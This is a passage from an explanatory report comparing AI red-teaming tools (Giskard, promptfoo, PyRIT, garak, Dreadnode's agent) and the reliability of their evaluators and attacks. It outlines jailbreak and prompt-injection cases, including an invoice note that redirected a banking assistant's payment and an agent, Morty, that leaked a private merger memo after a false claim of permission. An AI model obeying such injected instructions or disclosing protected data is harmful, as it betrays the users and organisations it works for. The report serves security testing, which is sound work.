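Messiaen and Berenstein (2026) write in *Announcing Giskard OSS v3* that Giskard has since rewritten the program because version 2 depended on so many machine-learning libraries that their versions often clashed, and because it stored everything in tables, which worked badly for conversations. They announced the new version as a beta on 2 April 2026. By November the current release was 3.0.1, and Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* described both main packages as stable.

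The first package, Checks, is for tests that a team writes itself. A scenario contains one or more messages to the application, and a check is a rule for the reply, written either in code or in ordinary language for a model to judge. The second package, Scan, generates scenarios from a description of the application. Giskard gives the example of a bank's support agent that must not give investment advice or disclose another customer's data. The vulnerability scan tries to make the application break the constraints in the description, so a rule the user forgets to mention may well go untested.

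A separate quality scan looks for wrong answers to ordinary questions. It writes questions from the company's documents and checks the agent's replies against those documents. If the bank's policy gives customers 120 days to dispute a card payment, this scan can catch an agent that states a different deadline. According to Giskard, Scan can also run garak on the same application, so a team can run both general and tailored attacks from one program.

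The library is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence. It runs on the user's machine, and the user chooses and pays the provider of the models that write and judge the tests. The commercial product, Giskard Hub, has a web interface for staff who don't write code, scheduled scans and alerts. The company says the Hub's scans also find more vulnerabilities than the free ones, so a clean result from the free scan is weaker evidence than a clean result from the Hub. Giskard warns that scan results don't guarantee safety or compliance.

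Version 2 could also test models that don't produce language. The user supplied a model and a dataset, such as a table of passengers with their age, sex and fare. The scan searched for groups on which the model did badly, along with signs of bias and weak robustness. It could turn its findings into a reusable test suite. Users can still install version 2, but Giskard no longer maintains it or updates its documentation, which covers models for tables, text and images. Version 3 accepts such models as targets, but the company does not plan to bring back the automatic scan for tables.

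### OpenAI buys promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, the company behind the tool. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were not public. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to create and manage AI agents, so that customers can test their agents there for prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools. It also promised to keep developing the open-source project. By 16 March Promptfoo was telling users that it had joined OpenAI and that the code remained under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code.

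OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to test its rivals' models. The Next Web pointed out that developers at many AI companies, including Anthropic and Google according to Promptfoo's website, had adopted promptfoo on the understanding that it did not belong to any one vendor. OpenAI can now decide which attacks to build first and how to grade the results. Its models are also the default attacker and grader. When a team uses the hosted service to test an application built on a rival's model, the successful attacks pass through OpenAI's servers. None of this shows that OpenAI has favoured its own models, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did.

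The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, address part of this worry in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. They promise to maintain the open-source tool for any AI model and to keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". They do not say who will see the test data or how OpenAI will keep the grading neutral.

So far the public record is consistent with their promise. The repository had 8,187 commits (saved changes to the code) in April, when Promptfoo described itself as part of OpenAI, and an August copy had 8,699. The MIT licence was still in place. In November the documentation still included examples of testing models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's.

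If OpenAI changed course, other developers could continue from the existing code, but they would have to replace the attacks that run only on Promptfoo's servers. OpenAI has also begun to sell a managed service for large customers, which OpenAI's *Red teaming* presents next to the free tool. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to put new features into the paid product first, and Promptfoo had the same reason before the sale.

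### Adoption

Two sets of figures for promptfoo circulated in March 2026, and they differ in both date and meaning:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 125,000 using the open-source tool | Over 350,000 have used it; 130,000 active each month |
| Fortune 500 companies | Over 30 running the enterprise platform in production | Teams at over 25% rely on promptfoo |

The Next Web's report on the purchase used the older figures, which Promptfoo had published when it raised $18.4 million. The newer figures come from the founders' announcement. A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, but this newer figure may include any company where a team uses the free tool. The older one counts companies that ran the enterprise product, so the number of enterprise customers may not have quadrupled.

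The developer figures are just as hard to compare. The total nearly tripled in eight months if the 125,000 were everyone who had ever used promptfoo, but barely changed if they were active users. All these figures come from the company and include people who use promptfoo only for ordinary quality tests. Cankurt's *Promptfoo* gives 26,900 GitHub stars in November 2026, several times as many as garak or PyRIT, though these also include stars from people who use it only for quality tests.

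Giskard has published less about its usage. Messiaen and Berenstein say that version 2 served "thousands of developers", including people who used it indirectly through a Databricks red-teaming toolkit. Cankurt's *Giskard* lists 5,800 stars in September 2026. Most of those stars must date from version 2, so they are a poor measure of how many people have moved to the new version.

### An agent that assembles the attack

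Users of promptfoo and Giskard choose the plugins or scans themselves. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, published in May 2026 by three Dreadnode employees, describes the company's agent, which makes that choice for the user. The agent writes a Python script that combines attacks suited to the user's goal, runs the script and reports the results. It can draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers. The user can then ask for changes in ordinary language, such as another attack on the same target.

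Dreadnode tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. The agent used three adaptive attacks, including Crescendo, and four prompt transformations, and also ran attacks without a transformation. It carried out 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code by hand.

The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%, which matches the 573 attacks that scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the paper classifies only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. It must therefore count the replies to the other 152 as refusals, and without them the rate is about 62%. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so any blind spot it has could affect both. Llama Scout was also an easy target, since 80% of the attacks succeeded by the paper's measure even without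 a transformation.

The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours rests on Dreadnode's own experience. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't compare the agent with expert testers. Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result, because using the agent requires access to its platform. The goals came from a general collection, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would find a failure like the shop's unauthorised refund.

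## How far the tools' results can be trusted

A red-teaming tool can mislead its user in two ways. Its evaluator can label replies wrongly, so the report contains false alarms or leaves out real failures. Its attacks can also miss a weakness, in which case even a perfect evaluator would not detect it. Researchers can test an evaluator by comparing its labels with those from people or another model. Testing the attacks takes more work, because someone has to set up applications and independently check what happened in them.

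### Fujitsu's 2024 comparison

In 2024 Brokman and colleagues ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, Meta's tool for testing models that write code, against four language models, sending about 5,000 prompts in total. The researchers labelled 1,045 of the attacks and replies by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of the tools' evaluators. garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at up to 37%. PyRIT's and Giskard's evaluators, which rely more on language models, were more reliable. The researchers left out ambiguous replies, so error rates in everyday use were probably higher. All four tools have changed since then, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

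Automated evaluators can record successful attacks as failures. One rule in Giskard treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so when a jailbroken model replied that it was willing to produce unethical content, Giskard recorded a failed attack. In another case, a multi-turn attack asked the target for two answers, one normal and one unrestricted. The target refused in the first and complied in the second. A model-based evaluator identified the harmful part but marked the whole attack as a failure because the response included a refusal.

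Brokman and colleagues also concluded from the success rates that garak had the best attacks. The rates don't support that ranking, because each tool sent its own prompts and scored the replies with its own evaluator. Garak's 55% success rate for jailbreaks on GPT-4o therefore can't be compared directly with PyRIT's 9%. The order also changed with the target model. Giskard's jailbreak success rate was higher than PyRIT's on Command R (57% to 8%) but lower on Mistral Small (18% to 30%).

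A tool's measured success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each prompt, and the older one had a single try. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A tool that keeps trying can look much stronger than one that sends each prompt once, even if its individual prompts are no better.

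Comparing two models with the same tool avoids these problems but not all errors. If α is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises and f the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake, the expected reported rate is

s · α + f · (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the evaluator is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the evaluator counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second. The second model looks less safe only because more of the evaluator's mistakes on it are failed attacks counted as successes.

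### garak's detectors against a model judge

Fujitsu's next study, *When Scanners Lie* (March 2026), examined only the evaluator. The researchers ran 25 of the attack categories in garak 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Both garak's default detectors and a model judge, Grok-4.1, then assessed the same pairs, so any difference in the success rate had to come from the evaluators.

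The two disagreed on more than 5% of cases in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To find out which was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the other verdicts. Measured against its labels, the default detectors were right 72% of the time on average and Grok-4.1 89%. The averages hide large differences:

| Attack category | Default detector | Grok-4.1 |
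|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Encoded instructions | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Latent injection (instructions hidden in longer texts) | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Leak replay (repeating training data) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Average of 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The score of 2% for misleading claims is too low to come from ordinary errors, because reversing the verdicts of a yes-or-no detector with that score would make it right 98% of the time. The detector and GPT-5.2 probably used different definitions of success in this category.

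The default detectors did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories: the last two attacks in the table, ANSI control codes, and test strings for antivirus and spam filters. Rules work very well for checking for an exact string or code, which probably explains part of this result.

These differences are a reason to replace only some of the detectors. Using Grok-4.1 for every category adds $5.25 to a scan that already costs over $14. Replacing the few detectors where the gain is largest raises accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for 15 cents, and replacing a further group raises it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaks at 89.9% with 17 replacements and falls to 89.3% when Grok-4.1 judges everything. Latent injection uses nearly half of the judge's input because its prompts are long, but the gain there is only two percentage points. The researchers used the same labels to choose the replacements and measure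 the results, so another team might gain slightly less. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 reached 88.1%, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone.

The study's main weakness is that its reference labels came from a model, GPT-5.2. Those labels agreed with a human annotator's on 93% of 200 samples, but the only annotator was the paper's first author. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 recorded a success and the annotator recorded a failure. Seven of those ten involved encoded instructions or ANSI codes, where GPT-5.2 sometimes accepted a partly decoded text as complete. A detector that correctly required the full text would have been marked wrong in such cases. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 may also make some of the same mistakes, which would make the 89% too high. The evidence that garak's results depend on the evaluator is much stronger than the evidence for any particular accuracy figure.

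### False alarms when real successes are rare

PyRIT has used model judges for years, and Microsoft has found both false positives and false negatives in their results. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that the judges sometimes flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content wrapped in disclaimers and polite language. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* page describes judges that gave plain refusals a high harm score because the refusals mentioned the dangerous thing the user had asked for.

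Microsoft therefore had people label several hundred replies and publishes how well the scorers match those labels. In Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, the most accurate of ten configurations agrees with the human labels on 83% of replies. It counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, which catches 96% of the real successes, but only 76% of the replies it flags are real successes. Another configuration uses a model to judge whether the reply met the objective. It's right about 89% of the replies it flags but finds only 70% of the successes. These figures imply that, for the same replies, the first scorer would report a success rate of about 61% and the second about 38%, while people counted 48%.

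About half of the replies in that collection were real successes. Against a well-defended target, successes are much rarer, and false alarms can outnumber them. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, model a scan of 1,000 attempts in which 5% really succeed. They assume that the evaluator recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures:

- Of the 50 real successes, it flags 45.
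- Of the 950 failures, it flags 285.
- Of the 330 flags in total, 45 are right, which is about 14%.

These are model predictions, not measurements, but the assumptions are realistic. Microsoft's figures imply that its most accurate scorer wrongly flags about 28% of failed attacks. With that scorer's error rates, 15% of flags would be correct.

A second judge that checks only the flagged replies can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false alarms. About 67 flags remain, and 57% of them are real successes, but the second judge also rejects about seven real successes. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Noumi and colleagues warn that prompting the same model twice is no substitute for a second judge, and they recommend using a model from another provider or a rule-based check.

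### Attempts that the evaluator cannot score

Sometimes an evaluator can't determine whether an attack succeeded, because the call to the target ends in an error, the model's provider blocks the reply, or the reply is in a format the evaluator doesn't support. When Noumi and colleagues tested PyRIT, they found that it recorded these cases as failed attacks.

Counting blocked replies as failed attacks can make a target look safer than it is, because content filters are most likely to block a reply when an attack is working. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, but a filter blocks ten of the harmful replies before the evaluator sees them. The tool then reports a success rate of 10%. Leaving out the blocked attempts raises the rate only to 11% (10 of 90). It would be more accurate to report that the rate lies between 10% and 20%, with ten attempts unscored.

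Whether a blocked reply should count as a failed attack depends on what the team is testing. If the filter is part of the product, the attack has failed because the user never sees the reply. If the team wants to know how the model behaves without the filter, the blocked reply doesn't show this.

PyRIT now makes some of these distinctions. According to Microsoft's documentation, PyRIT's refusal scorer counts a fully blocked reply as a refusal without consulting a model, but scores the remaining text if the provider blocked only part of the reply. DefectDojo, a platform that collects findings from security tools, lists "undetermined" and "error" as PyRIT outcomes alongside success and failure. It imports undetermined attacks so that a person can read the conversation, but does not import failures, so a blocked reply that PyRIT classed as a refusal could be missing from DefectDojo. Inspect,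 the evaluation tool of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), leaves unscored attempts out of the success rate and counts them separately, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, so users can see how many are missing.

### Do the attacks find real weaknesses?

A better evaluator cannot reveal vulnerabilities that the attacks missed. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the attacks themselves, using 46 scenarios built around ten open-source agent applications, including a coding agent, an online shop and a banking assistant. Each scenario specifies a violation that the attacker should cause and what access the attacker has. An oracle, a check independent of the tool, then examines logs and application data to see whether the violation happened. In a scenario about unauthorised refunds, for example, it looks for payments newly marked as refunded, regardless of what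 the agent wrote in its reply.

The researchers ran PyRIT, promptfoo, Dreadnode's agent and DeepTeam, another red-teaming framework, three times on each scenario:

| Tool | Successful runs (of 138) | Scenarios with at least one success (of 46) | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 120 seconds |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 68 seconds |
| promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 | 133 seconds |
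| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 | 123 seconds |

At least one of the four tools succeeded in 18 scenarios, and all four succeeded in 12 of these. A team that already used PyRIT would have gained only three scenarios by adding the other three tools. In four scenarios just one tool succeeded, in a single run, so even these small differences may be due to chance. No tool succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, a smart home or an agent that manages servers.

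The researchers counted partial success as success, so a successful run did not always achieve everything the attacker wanted. In the coding agent's scenario about stolen credentials, each successful run revealed only one of the four credentials. PyRIT achieved the full objective in 29 of its 35 successful runs, Dreadnode in 27 and promptfoo in 25.

One of the promptfoo attacks that Zhou and colleagues describe took place in Clawith, a workplace application in which several agents work together. A private agent held a management-only memo about a planned merger. Posing as an ordinary employee, promptfoo asked another agent, Morty, for the memo's contents. Morty refused at first. In the fourth message, promptfoo claimed that the project lead had given permission, and Morty accepted this without checking. After the fifth, Morty asked the private agent for the information and posted it in the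 group chat. The oracle found all three protected facts.

In the banking case, promptfoo put instructions in a note on an invoice. The assistant read the invoice to help a user pay it, chose the attacker as the recipient and asked the user to confirm, at which point the test ended. The oracle counted an attack as successful only if the payment was completed, so it recorded a failure, although the note had apparently redirected the assistant. Whether the money would have gone to the attacker depended on how carefully the user read the confirmation request. A team that saw only the recorded failure could miss how close the attack came to succeeding.

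### Why a failed attack does not show that the target is safe

GreyZone's success rates apply to a limited set of conditions. The target applications ran on small models, GPT-4.1 mini in eight cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in two, so the results may differ for applications built on stronger models. Direct attacks had at most ten messages, and an attack hidden in outside content had only one try. All the attackers in the main test were GPT models. The researchers did not test garak or Giskard. They also gave each tool a specific violation to aim for, so the test doesn't show whether promptfoo would have identified the same violation from a description of the application.

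The share of weaknesses that the tools found is also unknown. They succeeded in 18 of 46 scenarios, but nobody knows how many of the other 28 a skilled attacker could have exploited. Some of those applications may have resisted because they were secure, and others because the attacks were poor.

The case studies show how easily a few failures can mislead. promptfoo failed in all three of its main runs on the Clawith memo but obtained the whole memo in the case study. It extracted a credential from the coding agent in two of three main runs but got nothing from ten messages in the case study.

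Chance alone can produce such results. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three times in a row. A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that an attack works less than 1% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. That conclusion would apply only to the attack as tested. A scan that stopped after three messages would have recorded the successful attack on Clawith as a failure.
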